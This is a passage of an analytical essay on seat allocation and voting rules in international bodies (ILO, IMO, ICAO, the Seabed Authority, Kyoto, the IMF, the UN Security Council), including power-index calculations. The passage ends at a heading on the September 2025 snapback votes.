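The ILO's ten states of chief industrial importance are currently Brazil, Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States. The Governing Body chooses them after an impartial committee has considered the selection, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the ILO's annual Conference. *تقرير رئيس مجلس الادارة 2025 2026* (2026), an annual report by the Governing Body's chair, includes an item on this procedure.

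### Liberia, Panama and the eight largest fleets

The best-known dispute over such a category concerned a committee of the IMO, which until 1982 was called the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization. Its first Assembly met in January 1959 and had to elect a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 states. Under Article 28(a) of the convention, "not less than eight shall be the largest ship-owning nations". The rest were to represent the major geographical areas and other countries with an important interest in maritime safety, such as those that supplied many sailors.

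The Secretary-General listed the members by registered tonnage, the total size of the ships on each country's register. Liberia came third and Panama eighth. Both ran flags of convenience, registers that foreign shipowners use for lower taxes or lighter regulation. Britain proposed that the Assembly vote on the countries one at a time, in list order, until eight had won a majority. Liberia lost by 14 votes to 11, with three abstentions, and Panama lost by 14 to nine, with five abstentions. The countries ranked ninth and tenth took their places, according to the International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960). At Liberia's request, the Assembly asked the Court whether the committee was lawfully constituted.

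Britain and the Netherlands argued that a large register did not make a country a large shipowner. Britain said that the ships "had really to belong" to the country, and that the Assembly could also consider whether the country had the expertise to contribute to maritime safety. Norway suggested calculating real ownership by taking a country's registered tonnage, subtracting foreign-owned ships, and adding ships that its own nationals had registered elsewhere.

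Liberia and Panama replied that registered tonnage was the only test and that the Assembly had no choice about the top eight. The United States supported them, pointing out that the two countries together had 15% of the world's active fleet. American companies owned many of these ships, which probably helps explain the US position.

### The Court's reasoning

The Court decided by nine votes to five that the committee was unlawful. It first rejected the argument that the word "elected" gave the Assembly a free choice. It held that the word took its meaning from the context and that "shall be" made the eight places obligatory. Every draft since 1946 had given the largest shipowning nations a majority of the committee. The drafts had used "selected" until the first days of March 1948, when "elected" replaced it without any recorded discussion.

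The Assembly also could not exclude Liberia for lacking an important interest in maritime safety. In the Court's view, any country with one of the eight largest fleets automatically had such an interest. If the Assembly could decide otherwise, it could exclude any state it liked, and most of Article 28(a) would serve no purpose.

The Court then interpreted "ship-owning" by reference to registered tonnage. The convention's conditions for entering into force depended on registered tonnage. The Assembly had also used it when it gave Japan and Italy seats on the Council, and four days after rejecting Liberia it decided to divide the organisation's costs mainly on the same basis. The measure was "practical, certain and capable of easy application", whereas tracing the nationality of every shareholder would be difficult. The Court added that safety rules would need the cooperation of the states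 that register ships, because those states have legal authority over them.

Two of the dissenting judges explained their votes. Helge Klaestad, the Court's president, thought an automatic test was incompatible with an election. Lucio Moreno Quintana thought ownership mattered more than registration because it reflected economic reality.

The point about costs is hard to answer, because the Assembly charged Liberia for tonnage that it had just refused to count towards a seat. The argument from convenience is weaker. Norway's formula would have taken more work than copying a list. But the committee needed only a ranking of the leading fleets, and approximate figures might have been enough for that.

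In 1961 the Assembly elected a new committee that included Liberia and Panama, the two large shipowning states it had left out in 1959. In 1965 it adopted an amendment requiring only eight of the ten largest shipowning states to be members, so it could lawfully leave out two. Since 1978 every IMO member has been able to sit on the committee.

Both countries now have seats in the shipping category of the Council (IMO, 2025). A state that loses a Council election would find it hard to repeat Liberia's argument, because the Council's criterion, "the largest interest in providing international shipping services", leaves the Assembly much more room for judgement than "the largest ship-owning nations", which refers to a ranking.

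### India and the measure of industrial importance

The ILO had faced a similar dispute soon after its foundation in 1919. Its constitution then reserved eight government seats for the states of chief industrial importance and let the Council of the League of Nations settle disagreements about the list. The organisers of the first Conference drew up a list that left out India, and India appealed.

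The organisers' indicators included totals, such as the number of industrial workers and the length of the railways, and ratios, such as industrial workers as a share of the population. India had a very large industrial workforce, but most Indians worked in farming, so the ratios counted heavily against it.

Which of two countries ranks higher can depend on whether industrial workers are counted in total or as a share of the population. Suppose one country has 20 million industrial workers among 300 million people, and another has one million among four million. The first has 20 times as many workers, but only about 7% of its people work in industry, compared with 25% in the second. Adding more indicators would only raise the question of how to weight them, which the IAEA's experts later failed to solve.

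India argued for the totals. In 1922 the League Council accepted India's claim and named it alongside Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. This was probably the better decision for an organisation that sets labour standards, since the total better indicates how many workers those standards could reach.

Belgium and Canada have since lost their places, so the seats are not quite as permanent as critics suggest. The Philippine PTV News report *Bello pushes ratification of amendments to ILO charter*, which covers a campaign to abolish the seats, wrongly implies that the same ten states have held them since the ILO was founded.

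### Russia's defeats at ICAO

Russia inherited the Soviet Union's place among the leading states on the ICAO Council and lost it in 2022. The next table gives its election results for 2022, from FlightGlobal, and for 2025, from ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026).

| Election and category | Seats | Votes for Russia | Votes for each other candidate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
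| 2022, air transport | 11 | 80 | 147–152 | 86 |
| 2025, air transport | 11 | 87 | 154–167 | 93 |
| 2025, navigation facilities | 12 | 62 | 150–176 | 93 |
| 2025, geography | 14 | 63 | 139–170 | 92 |

In both 2022 and 2025, 11 candidates stood for the 11 seats in the air transport category. Russia lost only because the rules require a majority. If the seats had gone to the candidates with the most votes, it would have won one unopposed. About 47% of the states voting supported it in each election, so its support in this category did not shrink as it did at the OPCW.

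Russia's total fell by 25 votes between the first and second ballots in 2025, which took place on the same morning. The second ballot had 13 candidates for 12 seats, so a government that voted for Russia had to leave out at least one other candidate, which it had not needed to do in the first. Evidently, some governments were willing to let Russia take a spare seat but not to drop another candidate to vote for it.

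### The empty seat

Russia's first defeat in 2025 left one seat vacant, and Russia asked for an immediate second ballot. Under Rule 60, if too few Contracting States win a majority, "there shall be another ballot" limited to the unsuccessful candidates. Russia would have been the only candidate and would have needed six more votes.

ICAO's legal director advised against a second ballot. He noted that the rule referred to unsuccessful states in the plural, but only one state had failed. The Assembly had also set a maximum number of seats for the category, so it did not have to fill them all. Russia answered that the Assembly had taken the same decision in 2022 on the understanding that it would not be a precedent. The Assembly's president ruled against Russia, and a majority upheld the ruling by a show of hands.

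Russia's reading was at least arguable. A plural in a legal text often covers a single case, and the rule's "shall" seems to leave little room for choice. But repeated ballots with one candidate could go on indefinitely, and the drafters seem not to have considered this.

Russia then asked to move the empty seat into the second category. The legal director replied that other states would need a chance to compete for it, which would mean suspending several rules. Russia lost another show of hands. After the second ballot, the Assembly moved the seat, which was meant for a leading aviation state, to the geographic category, where it had also gone in 2022.

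### The IMO elections

The IMO Assembly elects its Council every two years, also by secret ballot. Russia lost its place in the shipping category in 2023 and failed to regain it on 28 November 2025. World Ports' *Russia Loses Bid to Rejoin IMO Council’s Top Category* describes the 2023 loss as the first in recent memory.

The winners in that category received between 141 and 154 votes, and Russia came last with 87, according to *How Ukraine War Cost Russia Its IMO Council Seat* in the Nigerian trade publication Ships & Ports. Russia also received 87 votes in the first ICAO ballot two months earlier, so the publication may have confused the two elections. *Italy Reconfirmed in IMO Council Category A*, from the Italian Embassy in London, reports that 169 of the IMO's 176 members were entitled to vote. If the figure of 87 is right, Russia lost despite receiving votes from slightly more than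 half of them.

Argentina, the eleventh candidate for the ten seats in the trade category, also lost. India came first in that category with 154 votes, according to a High Commission announcement reported in DT Next's *India re-elected to International Maritime Organisation Council with highest vote*.

### Merit and politics in the votes

The same ten states won ICAO's air transport seats in 2022 and 2025. Economic importance clearly helps a candidate, though its effect is difficult to separate from the advantage of already having a seat. But vote counts are a poor guide to relative importance. Italy received the most votes in the IMO's shipping category, although Greece, China and Japan have much larger fleets. Diplomacy and general goodwill presumably explain Italy's result.

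The campaign against Russia was openly political. MarineLink's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025) reports that Britain's transport department said it had lobbied other members to keep Russia off the IMO Council. In the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Russia blocked from ICAO Council*, the transport minister argued that an aggressor could not belong to such a council.

Some of the objections did concern aviation. Malay Mail (2022) reported that Western governments accused Russia of illegally confiscating hundreds of foreign jets, which Russia denied. Lithuania also complained of repeated violations that endangered flights. It seems fair to consider how a state treats other countries' aircraft when choosing a council that oversees aviation, even though the criteria for the seats do not mention conduct.

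These elections can leave a council without a state whose cooperation it needs. Russia controls more airspace than any other country, and its route across Siberia is important for flights between Europe and East Asia. Since 2022 it has had no vote in the Council, where members adopt aviation standards. It is hard to judge whether this has made Russia less cooperative, because the war and sanctions had damaged relations before it first lost a Council election.

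### ICAO's enlargement to 40 seats

ICAO members signed a protocol in October 2016 to enlarge the Council from 36 seats to 40. It needed 128 ratifications and was nine short in October 2025. Ecuador supplied the last one needed, according to CAPA's *ICAO to elect four additional Council member states in Nov-2026* (2026), and the protocol took effect on 12 June 2026.

A fixed ratification target helped the ICAO protocol. Under Article 94 of the Chicago Convention, the Assembly sets the number of ratifications required when it adopts an amendment, and the number must be at least two-thirds of the membership at the time. The requirement has not risen as ICAO has gained members, whereas the IAEA's amendment needs more ratifications as new members join. The ICAO protocol also kept the existing categories and did not require members to agree on a regional list first.

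An extraordinary Assembly filled the four seats on 20 November 2026. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). TRT Haber's *Türkiye, Uluslararası Sivil Havacılık Örgütü Konsey üyeliğine seçildi* reports 158 votes cast. The enlarged Council serves until 2028, according to Thome's *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026).

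The ICAO Council now has 40 members, so a decision needs 21 votes instead of 19, including in disputes such as the one over flight MH17.

### The IMO and ILO amendments

In December 2021, the IMO Assembly adopted an enlargement of the IMO Council from 40 seats to 52. The shipping and trade categories would have 12 seats each, and the third category would have 28. Members would serve for four years instead of two. States with the largest shipping and trade interests would together gain four seats, but their share of the Council would fall from 50% to 46%.

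The amendment takes effect a year after two-thirds of the IMO's members, or 118 of 176, have accepted it. It was not in force when the Assembly elected the current Council in November 2025, again with 40 members. The previous enlargement, from 32 seats to 40, took nine years.

The ILO's amendment, adopted by the Conference in 1986, has been pending much longer. It would abolish the ten reserved seats and double the Governing Body to 112 members: 56 governments, 28 employers and 28 workers. Nearly all the government seats would be divided among four regions, with equal weight given to each region's number of states, population and economic activity. A country with a large economy would still help its region obtain seats, but would have to win one itself.

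Article 36 of the ILO Constitution requires two-thirds of members to ratify an amendment, including at least five of the ten states of chief industrial importance. Any six of the ten can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it. India and Italy have ratified the 1986 amendment, so three more of the ten are needed unless others have ratified recently. Brazil and China do not appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Instrument for the amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*. The Governing Body asked in 2025 and 2026 for a special event to promote ratification, and the ILO scheduled one alongside the June 2026 Conference, according to the ILO's *High-Level Event to promote the ratification of the 1986 Instrument of Amendment* (2026).

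A reserved seat matters most to a state that might lose an election. India came first in its IMO category and won its ICAO seat easily, so it risks fairly little by giving up its guaranteed ILO seat. Russia has repeatedly lost elections in both organisations, so it has a strong reason to keep its guaranteed seat at the ILO.

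## Chambers, double majorities and weighted votes

A reserved seat guarantees a state a vote, but the other members can still outvote it. States that would bear most of the burden of a decision usually want more protection, but giving each of them a veto would let any one government block every decision. The ILO's rule on amendments is a compromise that lets any six of ten industrial states block an amendment together. Some treaties apply a similar rule to ordinary decisions by counting votes separately within each of several groups, and others give members different numbers of votes.

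### The Seabed Authority's five groups

Industrial countries disliked the voting rules in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, partly because developing states could outvote them on the Council of the International Seabed Authority, the deep-sea mining regulator. Governments rewrote the rules in the *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1994). The Council now has 36 members in five groups. Most members belong to a chamber, a bloc that can stop a decision by majority vote.

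| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: consumers | 4 | States with over 2% of world consumption or net imports of the metals concerned | Its own |
| B: investors | 4 | Chosen from the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining | Its own |
| C: exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same minerals from their own territory, at least two of them developing states that depend on the trade | Its own |
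| D: special interests | 6 | Developing states, such as islands, landlocked states and those with large populations | Shared with developing states in Group E |
| E: geography | 18 | States from all regions, to balance the Council as a whole | Developing states share Group D's; the others have none |

A state that qualifies for several interest groups can represent only one. Each interest group nominates exactly as many candidates as it has seats. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, concludes that the Assembly of all members can only confirm the groups' choices. The International Seabed Authority's *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026) records that governments promised the five regions a total of 37 seats, one more than the Council has, so every region except Eastern Europe agreed to take a turn giving up a seat during the first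 four years.

The Council must try for consensus first. If that fails, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and no chamber may have a majority against it. When all 36 members vote, any 13 can defeat a proposal by voting no. Three members of a four-member chamber can also defeat it, even if the other 33 members vote yes, so blocking a decision takes at least three states.

The chambers protect some members less than others. Developed states that sit on the Council only for geographical balance have no chamber, so they can block a decision only as part of a group of 13. The developing states' chamber is much larger than the others, and the US government estimated in 1994 that blocking a decision in it would take 11 votes. A few matters, including the rules for mining and for sharing the proceeds, still require consensus, which gives every Council member a veto. The 1994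 agreement limits the effect of a veto on mining rules by requiring the Council to consider pending mining applications if it has not finished the rules within two years of a state's request.

### Overruling the experts

A company that wants to explore or mine submits a plan of work, which the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission examines first. The Commission has 41 expert members and decides by simple majority. If it recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only with two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not act within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan takes effect. Because the Council must vote to reject the plan rather than to approve it, delay and abstention favour the applicant.

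In a four-member chamber, a 2–2 split is not a majority, so two consumers or two investors can save a plan that the other 34 Council members want to reject. One member can do so alone if the other three in its chamber are absent or abstain. If the Commission instead recommends rejection, the Council can still approve the plan under its ordinary rule.

The rule was meant to keep politics out of licensing and to reassure companies that had spent years on exploration. In practice, it also moves much of the decision to the Commission. The agreement's section on decision-making does not bar a state from voting on a plan submitted by its own company.

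### The inquiry into Nauru Ocean Resources

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explores the seabed under contracts held by two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining. Nauru and Tonga sponsor the subsidiaries. In 2025 the company began applying through a US subsidiary to mine the seabed in international waters under American law. The United States has never joined the convention, and the Authority regards mining outside its system as illegal.

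In July 2025 the Council asked for more information from contractors at risk of noncompliance. NORI called the decision unlawful. In March 2026 the Commission identified two contractors as possibly noncompliant and gave NORI until the end of May to answer its questions. NORI asked what the questions meant and what their legal basis was, and the Commission's chair replied that the Commission was not in session. In June NORI sued before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a court separate from the Council's voting chambers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that this case and a parallel one by the Tongan subsidiary were the court's first contentious cases.

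NORI wanted the court to suspend the inquiry. The court let it continue but unanimously ordered the Authority to observe due process and explain its questions, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026).

On 20 July 2026, the Council followed the Commission's recommendation and extended NORI's exploration contract by five years. On 24 July, it reaffirmed the inquiry in the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) and declared that the extension did not prejudge the result. It told the Commission to clarify the questions and gave the contractors until the end of its next session to answer. The Council has made no finding, and one seems unlikely before the middle of 2027.

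Greenpeace called the extension a "dangerous precedent", as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports. The 1994 agreement requires an extension when a contractor has tried in good faith to follow its plan, and critics doubted NORI's good faith. But the Authority had already assured the court that it would keep the extension and the inquiry separate. Many delegations wanted the same, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Contractors from Germany and China received extensions at the same meeting, so those two governments had a further reason to prefer a predictable procedure.

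The case provides little evidence of how chamber voting works under pressure, because the Council adopted its decisions without using it. It is also unclear whether the reversed vote for plans of work covers extensions. A finding against NORI would presumably be an ordinary question of substance, so three of the four investors could block it. In November 2026, The Metals Company said it expected a US decision on its application by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

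### Donors and recipients

At the Seabed Authority, a chamber can block a proposal only by a majority vote against it. A double majority is harder to obtain because it requires a majority for the proposal in every group, so a tie in any group blocks it.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Its Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If consensus fails, a decision requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority in each half. With all 14 voting, two-thirds means ten votes. Seven votes from one half and three from the other would reach that total but fall short of a majority in the second half. Four members of the same half can therefore block a decision, whereas the two-thirds rule alone would require five. The extra protection is small, but it prevents donors from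 imposing conditions, or recipients from spending the money, with the support of only a few members of the other half. In practice the Committee works by consensus.

### The Kyoto enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries and created a compliance committee with an enforcement branch. The plenary elects the branch's ten members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. A decision needs three-quarters of the votes cast, a majority of the members from industrialised countries, and a majority of those from developing countries.

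The usual split is four members from industrialised countries and six from developing ones. If all ten vote, a three-quarters majority requires eight votes, so any three members can block a decision. Two members from industrialised countries can also block it, because a 2–2 tie denies the required majority within their group. The double majority gives developing-country members no extra blocking power, since they would need three votes to deny a majority within their group of six. Only industrialised countries had emission limits, so the rule gave extra protection to the group from which every accused state would come.

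That group did not use it to prevent findings. Between 2008 and 2012 the branch considered eight states and found seven of them in noncompliance. It suspended six of the seven, Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania, from the Protocol's emissions trading. The seventh was Slovakia. The branch dropped the eighth case, against Canada, because Canada had since set up the emissions registry it lacked.

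Greece's case was typical. Expert reviewers reported that its system for estimating emissions had deteriorated when responsibility for it changed hands. The branch suspended Greece in April 2008 and readmitted it in November, after Greece repaired the system. In a more contentious case, Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to its baseline, relying on a concession under the parent climate convention, but the branch ruled that the concession did not carry over to the Protocol. Croatia appealed to the plenary, which could have overturned the ruling only by a three-quarters vote, but later withdrew the appeal and corrected its figures. All six suspended states were trading again by the end of 2012.

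This is a better record than most treaty councils have, though the cases were fairly easy. They concerned accounting more than excess emissions, the faults could be fixed within months or a few years, and none of the seven countries was a great power. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, announced its withdrawal from the Protocol in December 2011, before the branch could judge it for missing the target. Using individuals as members probably helped the branch reach decisions, but did not guarantee them. The committee's other branch, which gives advice and also consists of individuals, considered complaints in 2006 that 15 industrialised countries had not submitted progress reports on time. In most of those cases, it could not reach a three-quarters majority either to proceed or to drop the matter.

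### Votes in proportion to money

The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, has a Council with 18 members from countries that can receive its funds and 14 from countries that cannot. If the Council fails to reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that have provided 60% of the contributions. A donor that gave 20% of the money cannot block a decision alone, but donors that together gave more than 40% can. Poor countries can also block a decision if those opposed make up more than 40% of the participating countries.

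As Wolfrum describes, the International Fund for Agricultural Development originally divided 1,800 votes equally among industrial countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. The last group shared its 600 votes equally, while the first two distributed most of theirs by contribution. Because each category's total was fixed, larger contributions did not shift votes from one category to another.

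Each member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has the same small number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota. The quota is roughly the member's financial subscription, measured in the Fund's own unit of account. Most decisions require a majority of the votes cast. Changing quotas, amending the Fund's articles or expelling a member requires 85% of all votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block these decisions alone.

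A member can block a decision alone whenever its share of the votes is larger than 1 − q, where q is the required share. With the present weights, the IMF could protect large minorities with a threshold as high as 83% without giving the United States a veto. Members deliberately preserved the US veto in the 1970s by raising the threshold for the most important decisions from 80% to 85% when the American share was falling towards 20%.

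The Fund can suspend a member's voting rights with 70% of the votes, as it did to Zimbabwe in 2003 over unpaid debts. The United States cannot block a suspension alone, but it can block its own expulsion or any ally's, because expulsion requires 85%.

### Votes are not the same as power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The two usual measures of influence are based on how often the member's vote would decide the result. The Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions that would lose if the member left, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members. The Shapley-Shubik index is based on members joining a coalition one by one. It is the share of all possible joining orders in which the member's votes make the total reach the required number.

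Suppose that member A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has one, and that a decision needs 51. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. A is essential to all three. B is essential only to AB, and C only to AC, because ABC would still win if either one left. A therefore has three of the five essential positions, and B and C have one each.

The six possible orders are ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. B brings the total to 51 or more in the first order, C does in the second, and A does in the other four. The table gives the results for this threshold and for a threshold of 85 votes.

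| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf, 51 needed | Shapley-Shubik, 51 needed | Both indices, 85 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| B | 49% | 20% | 17% | 50% |
| C | 1% | 20% | 17% | 0% |

When a decision needs 51 votes, B has no more power than C, despite having 49 times as many votes. At a threshold of 85, A and B each have a veto and C is irrelevant. A loses some power because it can no longer choose between two partners. A large member that wants to pass decisions may therefore prefer a lower threshold than one that mainly wants to block them.

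The Banzhaf index can also measure the effect of the Kyoto branch's double majority, which gives members from industrialised countries modestly more power. Under a plain three-quarters rule, each of the ten members would have 10% of the power. Under the double majority, each of the four members from industrialised countries has 11.1% and each of the other six has 9.3%.

Neither index accounts for who is likely to vote with whom. If B and C in the example are close allies, they can offset A far more often than one would expect from the indices. The indices are useful for comparing rules before anyone knows the issues, but much less useful for predicting the vote on a particular accused state.

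### Categories that outlast their reasons

Groups that made sense when a treaty was drafted can be hard to change later. The 1994 agreement guarantees a seat in the Seabed Council's consumer group to the state that had the largest economy when the convention came into force that year. That state is the United States, which would be entitled to the seat if it joined, even if its economy were no longer the largest. Another seat goes to the largest economy in Eastern Europe, which is Russia. Wolfrum compares the American seat to permanent membership of the Security Council.

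The elections also suggest entrenchment. The International Seabed Authority (2014) lists Italy and Russia as winners in the consumer group and France, Germany and South Korea in the investor group. The International Seabed Authority (2026) put forward the same five in a draft decision for the term beginning in 2027. Some continuity is natural among investors, since exploring the seabed takes decades, but it is harder to explain among consumers. The International Seabed Authority's *Indicative list of member states of the ISA* (2026) ranks Indonesia second in the world with 9.0% of consumption, behind China with 50.6%. Italy does not appear on that list and presumably qualifies through its imports. Indonesia may not have sought a consumer seat, but a group that chooses its own representatives has little reason to give a seat to a newcomer.

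The International Seabed Authority updates its lists from trade statistics, so a state can enter or leave a category without a treaty amendment. The Montreal Protocol's division between developed and developing countries is more rigid. China still counts as developing, although it has become the largest producer of several of the chemicals the treaty controls. IMF quotas can change only with 85% of the votes, so the United States, which has the most to lose from a redistribution, can block one.

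### Rewarding size

Weighted votes give more influence to states that already have more, and the measure used to set the weights may reward the wrong thing. Under the original 1987 Montreal Protocol, tightening the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals required the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of total consumption. The heaviest users therefore had the most say over restricting the chemicals. In 1990 the members replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries, mainly to bring in large developing countries such as China and India.

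There is a reasonable case for the older rule, since limits that the main users reject would achieve little. Contributions are a safer basis for votes than consumption, because a state gains votes by funding the common work rather than by adding to the problem, but they still favour rich states. The Global Environment Facility's rule deals with this better than the IMF's, because a decision needs the support of most countries as well as of the donors who gave most of the money.

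### When a group protects its own member

An accused state needs fewer allies to block a finding if a small group within the organ can do so. On the Seabed Council, an accused investor would need only two allies among the other three investors, compared with 12 in the Council at large. Barring it from voting would make a finding harder to block under some rules but not others. The table assumes a four-member group in which everyone entitled to vote does so.

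| Group rule | Allies needed if the accused votes | Allies needed if it is recused and the group counts only the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A majority against blocks the finding | 2 | 2 |
| The finding needs a majority in favour | 1 | 2 |

Under the Seabed Council's rule, an accused state in a four-member chamber needs two allies to block a decision, with or without recusal, because removing its vote also lowers the number needed for a majority. If the chamber still counted as having four members after recusal, the accused would need all three of the others. Under a double majority, recusal doubles the number of allies it needs, from one to two.

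The Kyoto cases show that a protected group does not always shield its members, at least when the penalties are mild and the judges sit as individuals. Governments judging a serious accusation against a close partner would probably be less impartial. A treaty could keep the group test for rules and budgets, which burden the whole group, and drop it for findings about one member. The Seabed Authority has not made that distinction. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported during the July session that the Authority's draft mining rules do not settle which organ would act when a contractor breaks its contract.

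## The Security Council veto and attempts to limit it

Any one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can block a penalty against an ally. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine of the 15 votes for a substantive decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member blocks a decision by voting no but not by abstaining, a reading that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes, but no member can veto them.

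### Why treaty bodies need the Council

The Security Council can bind nearly every state, whereas a treaty organ can impose only the penalties in its own treaty, and only on that treaty's members. UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter duties override those in other agreements. If the Council bans sales of centrifuge parts to a country, the ban also applies to governments that voted against it or had already promised to supply the parts.

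The Council can do this without a referral. It decides for itself whether a situation threatens international peace, so it can act without a finding of breach or ignore a finding that has been made.

A treaty body's finding loses much, but not all, of its value when a permanent member protects the accused state. Other governments can cite the finding to justify their own sanctions, and the treaty body can still apply its own penalties, as the OPCW's Conference did against Syria in 2021. A referral also makes a public hearing more likely, since no permanent member can veto a meeting. However, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the September 2026 referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably stop any further pressure at the Council (quoted in Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

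### How much power the veto gives

The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often a member's vote would complete a majority if members joined in random order. An elected member of the Council does so only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. Its chance of joining ninth is 1/15. The eight members ahead of it can be any of C(14,8) = 3,003 sets, of which C(9,3) = 84 include all five permanent members. Its share of the power is therefore

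1/15 × 84/3,003 ≈ 0.0019

The ten elected members together have 1.9%, and the five permanent members divide the other 98.1% equally.

| Decision and index | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
|---|---|---|
| Substance, Shapley-Shubik | 19.6% | 0.19% |
| Substance, Banzhaf | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Procedure, either index | 6.7% | 6.7% |

On questions of substance, a permanent member has about 105 times the power of an elected one by the Shapley-Shubik index but about ten times by the Banzhaf index. These figures differ too much for either to be taken literally. Both indices also assume that every member votes yes or no, but permanent members often abstain on resolutions they dislike, which makes elected members' votes more valuable. Any seven members can also stop a decision by withholding their votes, so elected members have considerable power when they act together.

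### What the Council did after referrals

| Referral by the IAEA Board | The Council's response |
|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Condemned the breach within a month; sanctions and special inspections were already in force |
| North Korea, April 1993 | Urged compliance by 13–0, with China and Pakistan abstaining; no sanctions until 2006 |
| Iran, February 2006 | Six resolutions by 2010, four of them imposing or tightening sanctions |
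| Syria, June 2011 | One closed discussion, no decision |
| Iran, September 2026 | Meetings, but no new measures by early December |

The size of the majority on the IAEA Board made little difference to whether the Security Council imposed sanctions. The referrals of North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006 had almost equal support, but only Iran's led to sanctions within the year. China had opposed referring North Korea, while both China and Russia had backed referring Iran.

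Negotiations, as well as the threat of a Chinese veto, contributed to the Security Council's inaction over North Korea. In June 1994 the United States was seeking support for sanctions when former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and revived negotiations. North Korea agreed that October to freeze its plutonium production, and the freeze lasted until 2002. When the Board referred North Korea again in February 2003, Council members expressed concern but took little other action.

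Russia and China also obtained concessions in return for supporting sanctions on Iran. In July 2006, the Council first ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. It imposed sanctions that December, after about two months of bargaining. The final text left Russia free to finish building a power reactor at Bushehr.

Syria's case came up just after NATO's air campaign in Libya had begun. Russia and China had let the Council authorise force there by abstaining, and later accused NATO of going far beyond its mandate. This probably made them less willing to let a case against another Arab government proceed, even one about a reactor that no longer existed.

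### Promises that needed another vote

The Council has twice unanimously promised to punish a future violation and then failed to do so because of a veto. In September 2013 it said it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the Charter if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. After the joint UN and OPCW inquiry blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions in February 2017. Nine members voted in favour, the minimum needed to pass, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Between 24 October and 17 November 2017 Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the inquiry, and in April 2018 it vetoed an American proposal for a new one.

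In December 2017 the Council decided to restrict North Korea's oil supplies further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in March 2022. Thirteen members voted on 26 May for an American draft to tighten the sanctions, but China and Russia vetoed it. They argued that more pressure would not bring North Korea back to negotiations.

Both governments had voted for the promises, but each promise depended on a second vote, by which time their interests had changed.

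### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem by reversing the second vote. The agreement, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), restricted Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed it without dissent in Resolution 2231, as UN Press' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records. The resolution lifted the earlier UN sanctions but included a procedure for restoring them, which diplomats call snapback. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the steps:

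1. A government that belongs to the agreement takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If that fails, the government can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", which starts a 30-day clock.
3. If no member submits a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
4. Unless the Council adopts such a draft before the 30 days run out, the old sanctions return automatically.

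Normally Russia or China could protect Iran by vetoing sanctions. Under snapback, the Council instead votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so any permanent member can restore the sanctions with a veto. No permanent member can preserve the relief alone.

The reversal changes the outcome when the members disagree, but it leaves the power indices unchanged, because a member whose vote decides whether relief continues also decides whether it ends.

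Russia and China probably accepted snapback because the same resolution lifted sanctions on Iran, their partner. Snapback could restore only sanctions that both had already supported, and it was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

### The votes of September 2025

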